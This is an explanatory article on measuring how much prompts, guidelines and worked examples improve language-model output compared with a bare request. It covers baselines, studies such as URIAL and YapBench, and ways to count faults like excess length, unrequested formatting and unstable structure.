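# How much prompts, guidelines and worked examples improve a language model's output over the bare model

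## What is added to a bare request, and how it can help

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and a prompt is the text someone gives it to work from. A prompt can be a single question or many pages of instructions, background facts, procedures and samples of good work. Companies that build products on language models put considerable effort into writing and maintaining long prompts, which also add to the cost of every use. In experiments so far, how much the extra text improves the output differs a good deal by model, by task and by what the text contains.

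A bare request is the task alone, with no guidance, examples or role, and it is the natural baseline for comparison. For example, a teammate might paste the transcript of Tuesday's project meeting into a chat assistant and type "Summarise this meeting for Dana, who couldn't attend." Anything the teammate adds to improve the result, from one line about length to a ten-page manual, is part of the prompt scaffold.

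### How added text changes the output

Language models handle text as tokens, chunks that are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the step. For a request x and an output y with tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, the probability of the whole output is

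P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

where the vertical bar means "given". Adding text s to the request turns P(y | x) into P(y | s, x). This is conditioning, and it is all that a prompt scaffold does. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that training has set, stay the same while it generates text; *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes them as "frozen". A style guide in the prompt therefore leaves no trace once someone removes it. While it is there, it makes some continuations likelier and others less likely.

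The probabilities cover the ways that any writer might continue the text, so an ambiguous prompt leaves many incompatible continuations open. The request about Dana's meeting, for example, fits a two-line note, a set of formal minutes and a detailed retelling about equally well. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) therefore advises writing prompts that fit the wanted continuation but not the unwanted ones.

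The gain from adding s on a task is the average score of outputs from P(y | s, x) minus the average score of outputs from P(y | x). If scores are percentages, the gain is in percentage points (pp). For example, a rise from 40% to 50% is a gain of 10 pp, or a relative gain of 25%. Papers do not always make clear which of the two they mean.

### Models, prompts and the programs around them

The response to a bare request depends heavily on how developers trained the model. A base model has learned only to continue text. It might follow the teammate's sentence with a summary, but equally with a second request or Dana's thank-you note, since any of these could come next in an email thread.

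Most people use a post-trained model, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) divides this training into three kinds: supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the form of an answer; preference tuning, which steers the model with a learned judge of quality; and reinforcement learning in which a program, such as a software test, scores the output. A reasoning model is a post-trained model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, without being asked. Conditioning works the same way in all these models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an AI assistant as a language model that completes the assistant's turns in a dialogue.

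Scoring a model with and without added examples goes back to GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues tested it with only an instruction (zero-shot), with an instruction and one solved example (one-shot), and with as many examples as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, accuracy was 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot, with no change to the weights. Typing plain requests became common after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and by 2026 much of the added text consisted of working documents for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. In *From Context to Skills* (2026), for instance, a "skill" is a short Markdown file placed before the system prompt.

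The system prompt is text that an application's developer places before the conversation, usually where the user can't see it. It often contains guidelines, which are written rules or procedures for how to make the output or what it should be like. It may also contain worked examples, which each pair a sample input with a good output. The harness is the program around the model that gives it tools, files and repeated turns. *Context Engineering* (Vishnyakova, 2026) explains that the model can only write a description of an action, such as a database query, while the surrounding program carries out the action and returns the result. A better harness can raise scores even if the prompt's wording stays the same, so researchers who change both at once cannot tell how much the wording helped.

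### Specifying, supplying knowledge and eliciting

Added text can help by specifying what the requester wants. The teammate might write that Dana will read the summary on her phone, that it should stay under 120 words, and that decisions should come first, followed by anything she has to do. These details narrow the range of acceptable answers rather than improve the model's ability to summarise. Without them, the model might produce excellent formal minutes that don't meet Dana's needs. Brown and colleagues noticed the same difficulty in their zero-shot tests, some of which they thought were unfairly hard even for people. For example, a request to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash" leaves the format and contents open.

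Leaving a requirement out of a prompt matters less when the requirement is an ordinary one. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions) and built prompts that each stated half of the requirements for a task. They ran the prompts on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini. Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which outputs met it by 22.6% on average. In 41.1% of cases, though, the outputs met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, so stating it would have added almost nothing.

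Added text can also supply knowledge that the model lacks. In Dana's team, "parked" means cancelled for the year. Nobody explains this in the meeting because everybody there knows it, so a model given the bare request will probably write in its summary that the team postponed the item. One line in the prompt defining the word fixes the error. A prompt can also describe a procedure that exists only inside one company, or an event later than the model's training data. Barolo gives the example of GPT-5, which came out in August 2025 with training data that ended in September 2024.

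Supplied knowledge can account for nearly all of a model's score. For *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 500 bodies of material that models would have seen rarely or never in training, such as the legal system of an invented country or the manual for an invented drone service, and set 1,899 tasks that depend on it. A task counts as solved only if the answer passes every item on a checklist, which averages 16.6 items. GPT-5.1, the best of the ten models tested, solved 23.7% of the tasks with the material in the prompt, and 0.9% of a random sample of 1,000 tasks without it. The contrast is cleaner than in most prompting experiments because the test's designers made sure that the model could not get the facts from anywhere else.

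The remaining possibility is elicitation, which means getting a trained model to show an ability that it already has but does not use by default. Early in Dana's meeting, the group agrees to launch on 14 March, but it later moves the launch to 21 March because the hall is unavailable. A summary from the bare request may give the earlier date. Suppose the teammate adds: "First list every decision, check whether a later remark changed it, and only then write the summary." This adds no facts about the team, and Dana already wanted the correct date, so if the right date appears more often, the model could already do the checking but the bare request did not get it to do so. The best-known case is chain-of-thought prompting, in which worked examples show the intermediate steps. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports gains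 from it only in models with around 100 billion weights or more.

In principle, one can sort any gain from added text into three kinds. The gain comes from specification if the text changed what counts as a good answer, and from knowledge if the text contained a fact that nobody could have worked out from the request. If the output improves with the same goal and the same facts, the gain comes from elicitation.

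A single addition to a prompt can help in several ways at once. Last month's summary, pasted in as a worked example, shows the length Dana's teammate prefers, may reveal what "parked" means, and may prompt a more careful reading of the transcript. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its examples or recognised tasks from training. Reynolds and McDonell argued for recognition, using French-to-English translation scored with BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. On the larger of the two GPT-3 versions they tried, Brown and colleagues' style of prompt scored 18.7 with no examples and 27.9 with ten. A plainer layout, with just the names of the two languages and a colon after each, scored 33.3 with no examples and 33.4 with ten. Ten sentence pairs could hardly have taught the model French, and they added almost nothing once the layout made the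 task obvious. This is one task on one old base model, but it shows that a clumsy bare prompt can make worked examples look far more valuable than they are.

Later work separated the two processes experimentally. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) distinguishes task recognition, where the model identifies a familiar task from the inputs and labels even if they are wrongly paired, from task learning, where it learns a new pairing from the examples. Film reviews marked positive or negative are so common in training data that a model can classify new reviews well even when the labels in the examples are wrong. When the labels are arbitrary symbols, the model needs correct pairs. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traces the two processes to different attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. Removing the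 recognition heads makes task recognition collapse, while removing the learning heads mainly lowers accuracy. Task recognition corresponds roughly to eliciting knowledge the model already has, and task learning to supplying new knowledge, so a worked example seems to help through more than one mechanism inside the model.

### What should change as models improve

Elicitation gains ought to shrink over time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents post-training itself as a form of elicitation, which draws out and amplifies valuable behaviour latent in the base model. If developers train a model to check for reversed decisions whenever it summarises a meeting, asking for the check adds nothing. There is also less room for improvement as models get better, since a model that already scores 95% can gain only 5 percentage points. These arguments don't apply to the meaning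 of "parked" in Dana's team or to her habit of reading on a phone, because a stronger model has no better access to either.

The prediction holds for a given task. Harder tasks may well expose new abilities that a model has and does not use unprompted.

Direct evidence is thin and comes from models that are now old. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, tested a strict set of rules on grade-school maths problems, including a ban on outside common sense. GPT-4o solved 88 of 100 problems with the bare question, 93 with a simple request to think step by step, and 97 with the rules. On 1,317 problems, GPT-5 scored 94.00% with the rules and 96.36% with the simple request. The rules' lead over the simple request on GPT-4o was only four problems in a single run. Their deficit on GPT-5 was about 31 problems, which is harder to attribute to chance and suggests that a prompt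 meant to draw out a model's ability can do harm once the model no longer needs it.

Results were less consistent across the three model families compared in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026). Older and newer models wrote Python functions with and without two sample input-output pairs. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 195, averaged over three runs.

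| Model | Without examples | With two examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 81.7 | 90.0 | +4.3 pp |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 85.0 | +1.2 pp |
| Qwen2 7B | 72.0 | 68.0 | −2.1 pp |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | 74.3 | +0.9 pp |
| Mistral-7B | 67.7 | 75.0 | +3.8 pp |
| Mistral-Large | 79.3 | 88.7 | +4.8 pp |

Rudyk and colleagues conclude that the effect of prompting techniques changes differently from older to newer models in each family, but the table supports this only weakly. Without examples, Qwen2.5 solved between 69 and 75 tasks depending on the run, a wider spread than its gain from examples. GPT-4o barely beat GPT-3.5-Turbo without examples, so comparing them gives little evidence of what happens as models improve. Besides, an input-output pair specifies what the function should return, so one would expect the steady gain seen in the Mistral family, where the newer model is also much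 larger.

Specifying requirements loses some of its value as models' defaults improve, but the loss is uneven. Yang and colleagues found that models reliably met unstated requirements about format in 70.7% of cases, but conditional ones, such as a warning when bad weather is likely, in only 22.9%. Post-training teaches models common preferences but mostly misses particular ones. Defaults also change when developers update a model. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, outputs became 48% less likely to be easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for skimmable text. Across the updates studied, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. An instruction that was redundant for one version of a model can therefore be useful for the next.

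Models still use supplied knowledge badly, so the gain from it could even grow if they learn to read more carefully. In the CL-bench tests, 55.3% of GPT-5.1's failed answers ignored relevant material in the prompt and 61.5% misapplied it, with many doing both. Newer models are not always more careful, however. GPT-5.2 solved 18.1% of the tasks, 5.6 percentage points less than GPT-5.1, and often broke constraints that the material stated outright.

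## Deciding what counts as the bare model

A badly run baseline makes any prompt scaffold look better. Research on training has the same problem. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, one of which reported a gain of 21.4 pp on maths problems from training with random rewards. Most of the seven gave the model a much lower score before training than its developer or standardised tests had reported. In quite a few cases, even the trained model scored below those earlier figures. Chandak and colleagues argue that correct prompt formats, better answer extraction and the recommended sampling settings could have produced gains as large without any training. They compared published figures and did not rerun the models, so better testing might have raised the scores after training too. Even so, the reported gains are a poor measure of how much the training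 helped.

Anyone who measures a prompt's effect has to make similar choices about which model to use, which interface to use, how much reasoning to allow, and how much to tell the model about the form of the answer.

### Base or post-trained model

For someone deciding whether to maintain a style guide, the relevant baseline is a post-trained model without the guide, because that is what they would otherwise use. Base models matter here mainly because researchers have used them to test how much of an assistant's behaviour a prompt can produce without further training.

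A bare request to a base model is hard to define, because the model may continue a question instead of answering it. Researchers therefore often wrap the question in a template, fixed text that marks where the answer should begin, and the choice of template can decide the result. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, on five sets of problems. It averaged 38.2% with the question alone, 23.8% with four worked examples, and 0.0% with a template describing a conversation between a user and an assistant. With the examples, the model therefore scored 24 points higher than with the conversation template but 14 points lower than with the question alone. Liu, Chen and colleagues suspect that the developers had trained this "base" model on questions joined to their answers, which would have taught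 it part of what post-training normally teaches.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) presented URIAL, the best-known attempt to replace post-training with a prompt. URIAL puts a system prompt and three worked examples, 1,011 tokens in all, before each request. The sample answers imitate a chat assistant by engaging with the question, listing points in detail and closing with a summary. GPT-4 used a 1-to-5 scale to rate answers to 800 ordinary requests on five qualities, such as helpfulness and depth, and ChatGPT rated the safety of answers to 200 harmful requests. These are the averages over all six ratings.

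| Model | Base, template only | Base, URIAL prompt | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama-2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |

Lin and colleagues also went through the post-trained Llama-2 7B's answers token by token. Given the same preceding text, the base model gave the highest probability to the same token at 77.7% of positions. The differences were mostly in stylistic words such as "However" and "Thank", and in refusals. The researchers took this as evidence that post-training mainly teaches style and that the knowledge is already in the base model.

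Later tests were less favourable. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, ran the method on MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations out of ten. In all nine pairs they compared, the post-trained model had a higher average than the prompted base model. On the first turn alone, the prompted base model scored higher in two pairs, both with models from the original paper. For the newer Llama-3 70B, the prompted base model averaged 6.40 and the post-trained one 8.74.

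The examples also contributed less than the 2023 results suggest. With the original sampling settings, which remove randomness and penalise repetition, the base version of Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn with no examples and 7.00 with the full prompt. In a related test, Zhao and colleagues deleted the questions from the three examples and kept the answers. The score was 6.94, compared with 6.99 for complete examples. It fell to 4.13 when the answers came from unrelated kinds of question. The examples seem to have helped mostly by showing what an answer looks like.

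*In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (Ponce and Etchegoyhen, 2025) repeated the 2023 comparison in English with other models and left safety out of the average. Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.45 as a base model, 3.85 with the examples and 4.62 after post-training. The smaller Llama 3.2 1B scored 1.99, 2.70 and 4.20, a wider gap between the prompted and post-trained models. For EuroLLM 9B, however, the prompted base model scored 4.27 and the post-trained one 4.29. Ponce and Etchegoyhen point out that the Llama models had gone through preference tuning and the EuroLLM models had not. The 2023 result therefore probably depended partly on the limited post-training of the models Lin and colleagues used for comparison.

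A base model can be a stronger baseline than its post-trained version. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, describe their entry in a competition where models recall facts, such as the area of a lake, without looking anything up. The base version of Gemma 3 27B scored 0.684 by completing unfinished sentences, and the post-trained version scored 0.568 through its chat format. The base model had worked examples and a vote over at least 64 sampled answers to help it, but the post-trained model also had a detailed prompt with examples.

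The wording of the questions does not explain the gap. In a smaller test on 100 areas, the base model got 88% right. The post-trained model got 59% right in chat format and 58% when given the same kind of unfinished sentence as the base model. With Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Nemo the difference was only 8 points, so the loss seems to come from particular training runs. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), which tests knowledge of statistical distributions, reports that post-trained models equalled or beat their base versions overall in every family, although the base versions did better on some tasks in the DeepSeek and Gemma 3 families.

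### Interface and reasoning effort

Most people use a post-trained model through a chat product, where the company usually adds a system prompt and sometimes web search or notes from earlier conversations. If Dana's teammate types the one-line request there, the model receives much more than that line. A programming interface, or API, is a better place to measure a bare baseline because it lets a developer write the system prompt or leave it empty. A test in the chat product is still useful to someone who will work in that product, but it measures what the new text adds to the company's setup, which may change without notice. Published baselines also differ. Lin and colleagues, for example, ran the post-trained models with the system prompts that their developers suggested.

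Even with an empty system prompt, a chat model normally receives its request inside a chat template, whose markers separate the user's turn from the assistant's. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that applying the template, with the rest of the prompt unchanged, lowered the accuracy of all six models tested on 200 maths questions. But in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sort news stories by topic, and the template raised its accuracy from 68.0% to 77.7%. A comparison with the bare model is therefore reliable only if both conditions use the template or neither does.

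Reasoning models add another choice, since many let the user set how much reasoning to do before answering. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (Liu, Sala and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter for GPT-5.4. In the experiment, models received strings of letters marked as matching or not matching a hidden pattern, and had to write the pattern as a regular expression, a compact notation for sets of strings. They worked either from an ordinary prompt with labelled strings or in a harness that returned strings the proposed pattern had got wrong and had the model reflect and try again. The table gives the share of 21 patterns that GPT-5.4 found, with one run for each pattern.

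| Difficulty | Reasoning effort | Ordinary prompting | With harness | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | Medium | 38.1% | 90.5% | +52.4 pp |
| Easiest | Extra high | 90.5% | 100.0% | +9.5 pp |
| Middle | Medium | 14.3% | 47.6% | +33.3 pp |
| Middle | Extra high | 71.4% | 95.2% | +23.8 pp |

On the easiest patterns, more reasoning raised the score exactly as much as the harness did, and once the model had one of them, adding the other helped little. The same could happen with a written procedure, particularly one that tells the model to check its work. The baseline should therefore run at the effort setting people will use in practice. If they could use a higher setting, it makes sense to test that as an alternative to the scaffold.

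### What the bare request leaves out

A bare prompt can fail because the model cannot do the task or because the prompt didn't specify the form of answer the scoring needs. Pecher and colleagues separated these causes in an experiment on film reviews. Their minimal prompts contained no instruction or list of labels, while their fuller prompts described the task and named the labels "positive" and "negative". A program searched the model's output for the labels and counted an answer only if it found exactly one. Averaged over ten wordings of each kind, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 14.2% with the minimal prompts and 91.3% with the fuller ones.

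Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the minimal prompts' 14.2% can hardly reflect the model's ability to judge a review. With those prompts, models often carried on describing the film instead of labelling the review. When Pecher and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two labels as the next token, the minimal prompts scored 84.8%. Both probabilities averaged below 1%, so this is a fragile way to read an answer, but it suggests that the models already had most of the ability. How much worked examples appear to help also depends on the prompt. Two examples for each label raised the minimal prompts from 14.2% to 58.1% and left the fuller prompts at 91.3%.

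Scoring by probabilities can mislead as well. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave Gemma-2 9B multiple-choice science questions in twelve prompt layouts. When they scored it by the probabilities it assigned to the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across layouts, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another model judged whether the written answers were correct, the standard deviation was 0.5 percentage points.

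The regular-expression experiment also tested the prompt's parts, this time on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The barest prompt contained a short instruction to infer a pattern from labelled strings. But the program that checked the answers accepted only an unusual notation, with spaces between successive letters and a plus sign for "or". In most programming languages a plus sign means "one or more", so a model could work out the right pattern and still fail by writing it in the ordinary way. In every condition, the model received strings it had got wrong and could try again. Each percentage comes from 21 runs.

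| Prompt | Easiest | Middle | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instruction only | 14.3% | 0.0% | 4.8% |
| Plus input format | 19.0% | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Plus output syntax and format | 71.4% | 33.3% | 23.8% |
| Plus both formats | 71.4% | 38.1% | 33.3% |
| Plus both formats and a request to reason | 71.4% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| All of these plus a solving strategy | 85.7% | 38.1% | 38.1% |

Most of the improvement came from stating the output syntax and format. The request to reason added nothing, perhaps because gpt-oss-120b already reasons before it answers. With the strategy, which came from an automatic prompt optimiser, the model solved three more of the 21 cases at the easiest level and one more at each of the others. Differences that small could be chance, since each pattern was run only once.

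A study of Slovak news coverage of migration shows an even sharper collapse. Harvan and colleagues (2025), in *The Brittle Compass*, removed the task description, the worked examples or both from a classification prompt. They scored the results with macro F1. For each label, precision is the share of items given that label that deserve it, and recall is the share of items deserving it that receive it. F1 combines the two:

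F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The table shows four of the tested models, and each score comes from a single run.

| Model | Full prompt | No task description | No examples | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
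| GPT-4.1 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.23 |

The scores suggest that the task was to decide whether a sentence concerned Slovakia. Judging by Harvan and colleagues' outline of the prompt, the "neither" condition kept only a general instruction to act as an expert text analyser, be precise and consider context. It apparently mentioned neither Slovakia nor the labels, so no reader could have known what to do.

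The scores also suggest that some models gave every sentence the same label. If there are two labels and a model always gives the one that is correct for a share p of the items, that label has precision p and recall 1, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). The other label has an F1 of 0, so the macro F1 is p / (1 + p). Llama 4 Scout, Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 12B all scored 0.2228 in this condition, which is what a constant answer would score if it were right for about 29% of the sentences. It is hard to see why else three different models would agree to four decimal places.

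Adding the task description to Llama 4 Maverick's prompt raised the score by 0.48 when the prompt had no examples, but by only 0.02 when it already had them. Either part was enough to convey the task, so removing one at a time makes both look nearly worthless. This is a reason to test parts of a prompt in every combination. Maverick is unusual in losing much without the examples, as most of the other models lost little or even improved.

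A baseline can also lose points because its prompt doesn't tell the model that it may give no answer. In the fact-recall competition, almost a fifth of the questions had no answer, such as where a living person died, and the correct response was an empty list. The organisers' baseline always answered, so it scored zero on these questions. This omission explains some of the gap between its overall score of 0.296 and Khalil and Mourad's 0.684.

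Length causes a similar problem in open-ended writing. When Lin and colleagues gave the Llama-2 7B base model ordinary worked examples, its answers averaged 87 words and scored 3.18. With the restyled examples and the system prompt, they averaged 200 words and scored 4.33. The longer answers may well have been better, but scorers often prefer length for its own sake, so we can't tell how much of the higher score reflects better answers. If a scaffold sets a target length, the baseline request should set it too, unless the test is meant to measure the effect of stating the length.

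### A recommended pair of baselines

Two baselines work best, both run on the same model with the same interface and effort setting. One is a careless bare request, as close as possible to what people type, such as the teammate's one line about Dana's meeting. The other is a minimal complete request, which adds the output format, any allowed labels, the length and anything else the scoring depends on, but no examples or advice about how to do the work. For Dana, it might be: "Summarise this meeting for Dana, who couldn't attend, in under 120 words, with decisions first and then anything she has to do."

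The careless request answers a practical question: how much better off would people be if they used the scaffold instead of what they type now? The minimal complete request shows what the guidelines and examples contribute once the model knows what the requester wants. The two fit together by simple subtraction:

full − careless = (minimal complete − careless) + (full − minimal complete)

In the regular-expression experiment, the prompt that states both formats can serve as the minimal complete request. At the easiest level, the full prompt gains 71.4 percentage points (pp), of which 57.1 pp come from stating the formats and 14.3 pp from everything else. At the middle level, the whole gain of 38.1 pp comes from stating the formats. Similarly, if a ten-page manual for meeting summaries produces clearly better results than the careless request but only matches the minimal complete one, Dana's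 team can replace the manual with a sentence.

The minimal complete request is harder to write when the material being tested is mostly specification, as a style guide is. If the baseline includes the guide's rules, the comparison no longer measures their effect. A baseline written by the author whose style the guide describes may also carry some of that style. A workable rule is to include only what a competent stranger would need to produce something the scorer could accept. For a product description, that might be the facts, the length and the file format, with the house rules on tone left to the guide.

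## Finding and counting the faults of bare output

A guideline can only correct a fault that the model has, and faults differ between models and change with new releases. It is therefore worth running the baseline requests several times and reading the outputs before writing any guidelines. The table lists the usual faults, with something to count for each.

| Fault | What to count |
|---|---|
| Excess length | Characters or words beyond a sufficient answer |
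| Unrequested headings and bullets | Headings, list items and bold phrases per 1,000 words |
| Format a program cannot read | Share of outputs that parse and have the right fields |
| Structure that varies from run to run | Spread of heading counts, section orders and lengths |
| Generic or repetitive prose | Passages that readers mark, by type, per 1,000 words |
| Missed audience | Questions that the intended reader cannot answer from the text |

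A high count is only a reason to look more closely. Bullets that annoy one reader may help another to find the decisions.

### Excess length

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, presented YapBench, a test of how much models add when a short answer would do. It has 304 English prompts: 126 factual questions, 118 requests for a single line of code, and 60 unclear inputs such as "help" or a row of dots, which call for a brief acknowledgement or request for clarification. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest answer that was still correct, clear and sufficient. A model's score on prompt i is the number of characters it adds to that:

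YapScoreᵢ = max(0, Lᵢ − Bᵢ)

Here Lᵢ is the length of the model's answer and Bᵢ the length of the sufficient one. For example, "What is the largest planet in our solar system?" needs only "Jupiter", which has 7 characters. The sentence "The largest planet in our solar system is Jupiter." has 50, so it scores 43. The overall score, called the YapIndex, is the average of a model's median scores in the three categories. Using medians keeps a few very long answers from dominating the overall score.

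Borisov and colleagues sent the prompts without a system prompt, so these were bare requests. The table shows some of the 76 models and settings they ranked, with the shortest answers first.

| Rank | Model | YapIndex | Unclear input | Factual question | One line of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| 3 | GPT-4 | 51.2 | 44 | 28 | 81.5 |
| 9 | GPT-5.2 | 86.8 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |
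| 11 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 97.0 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| 14 | GPT-5 | 100.7 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 |
| 21 | GPT-4o | 167.2 | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 |
| 30 | Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 226.0 | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 |
| 76 | GLM-4.5 | 1,427.0 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |

The least wordy model was one of the oldest. Newer models tended to be slightly wordier, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21 among the 57 models with known dates, so release date accounts for about 4% of the variation. Models also differed in where they added text. GPT-5 was very brief on factual questions and long-winded on unclear input, while GPT-4o mostly added explanation around code. A rule such as "be concise" would therefore have to cut different kinds of text in each. Turning on reasoning had no consistent effect on how wordy the visible answer was. The YapIndex rose from 267.3 to 800.3 for Qwen-Plus, fell from 426.2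 to 215.0 for DeepSeek-V3.2, and barely changed for Claude Opus 4.5.

Small differences in this ranking mean little. Many models have a median of 40 to 50 extra characters on factual questions, which is about what it takes to answer in a full sentence. Few readers would object to that. Borisov and colleagues didn't check whether answers were correct, because they considered the questions trivial for these models, so a short wrong answer would score well.

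The same method works for longer outputs. Someone who knows what Dana needs could write sufficient summaries of a few meetings, and the team could compare their lengths with those of the model's summaries. If the sufficient summary of a meeting has 110 words and the model's has 260, the model's is about 2.4 times as long as necessary.

Length isn't a fault when the reader needs the detail, as in teaching, step-by-step instructions or a delicate message. Borisov and colleagues plan to add such tasks as a control, so that the benchmark doesn't reward models for being curt. If Dana has to defend the new launch date to a client, a sufficient summary should include the reasons for the date, so a longer output would have less excess.

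### Why training rewards length and lists

Preference tuning usually relies on people's choices between pairs of answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains how this can make a model wordy under direct preference optimisation, a method that raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. If the chosen answers are systematically longer, each update pushes the model towards verbosity as well as towards better writing.

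In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), a standard form of reinforcement learning doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method that took length into account raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 and kept the average length almost unchanged, at 1,178 tokens, so most of the extra length was evidently unnecessary for the improvement.

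Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested which features preference models favor, both in reward models used in training and in language models used as judges. They rewrote answers so that the two versions differed mainly in one feature. The preference models chose the version with list-like structure 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. The reward models' choices differed from people's on only about 15% of the pairs that tested structure, but on more than half of those that tested jargon or vagueness. A model trained on such rewards may therefore use jargon that readers generally don't like, as well as lists that they do.

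Developers can reduce the pressure towards length, but doing so risks other errors. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which two such corrections more than doubled the reward model's failures on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. Some reward models tested in *One Bias After Another* (2026) had been trained to remove length bias, so excess length may become less common.

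### Headings, bullets and broken formats

A short program can count unrequested formatting because chat models usually write it in Markdown, which marks headings with a hash sign and bold text with asterisks. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked twelve models for 1,000-word essays on everyday topics, without mentioning format, and counted headings, bullets, numbered lists and bold text. GPT-4.1 produced 6.27 of these per 1,000 words and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 6.15. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 produced 0.96, and GPT-5.4 produced none.

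Unrequested formatting in essays therefore seems to be fading, at least in these two companies' models, and in Freeburg's tests a one-line instruction removed nearly all of it from the other models. Technical answers may be different. When Borisov and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a single Git command, it added a title, an explanation, sample output and a list of variations. Fault counts from one kind of text are a poor guide to another, so a team should count faults in output from its own task.

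Output that a program cannot read has also become rarer. The usual test case is JSON, a notation for structured data. *Springdrift* (2026) lists the typical errors as missing commas, unescaped quotation marks, truncated output and invented field names. A parser catches the syntax errors, and the invented names can be caught by checking the output against a schema, a formal list of permitted fields and values.

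Valid output can still have the wrong content. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models on customers' orders. With the schema described only in the prompt, GPT-OSS 120B followed it every time but got the content right in 83.0% of cases. Qwen3-30B-A3B also had perfect schema validity but got only 31.3% right. Parse success and correct content therefore need separate counts. The baseline for parse success should be the minimal complete request, which states the format.

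### Structure that varies from run to run

The program picks tokens partly at random, so the same request can produce differently organised answers. This hardly matters for a single summary, but it matters more if Dana gets one every week and has to hunt for the decisions each time, or if a company compares this month's categories with last month's.

Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, had models answer the same questions about customer feedback ten times, such as the top five reasons why customers had written. If two runs return K₁ and K₂ themes and M of them match in meaning, the "theme churn" between the runs is

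churn = 1 − 2M / (K₁ + K₂)

Churn between two runs is 0 if all the themes match and 1 if none do. Claude Opus 4.8, given 1,000 records at once, had an average churn of 0.765, which is equivalent to about 1.2 matching themes between two runs of five themes each. Differences in wording may explain some of this churn, because a program decided which theme names were close enough to match. But under the same matching rule, an agent that used the same model and looked up stored categories had a churn of only 0.104. Churn doesn't measure accuracy because, as Bagal and colleagues point out, a stable system can repeat the same wrong answer.

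Invalid output also returned when inputs were long. With 5,000 records, the model tested without stored categories gave only three valid answers out of five for each question.

Counting sections is a good place to start. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) examined repeated attempts by language models to extract the structure of a prompt. Around half of the disagreements were about the number of elements, and only 19% were about their labels.

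A simple test for one's own task goes as follows:

1. Run the same request 20 times, each in a new conversation, with the same model and settings.
2. For each output, record the number of headings, the order of the sections, the word count and whether the required format parses.
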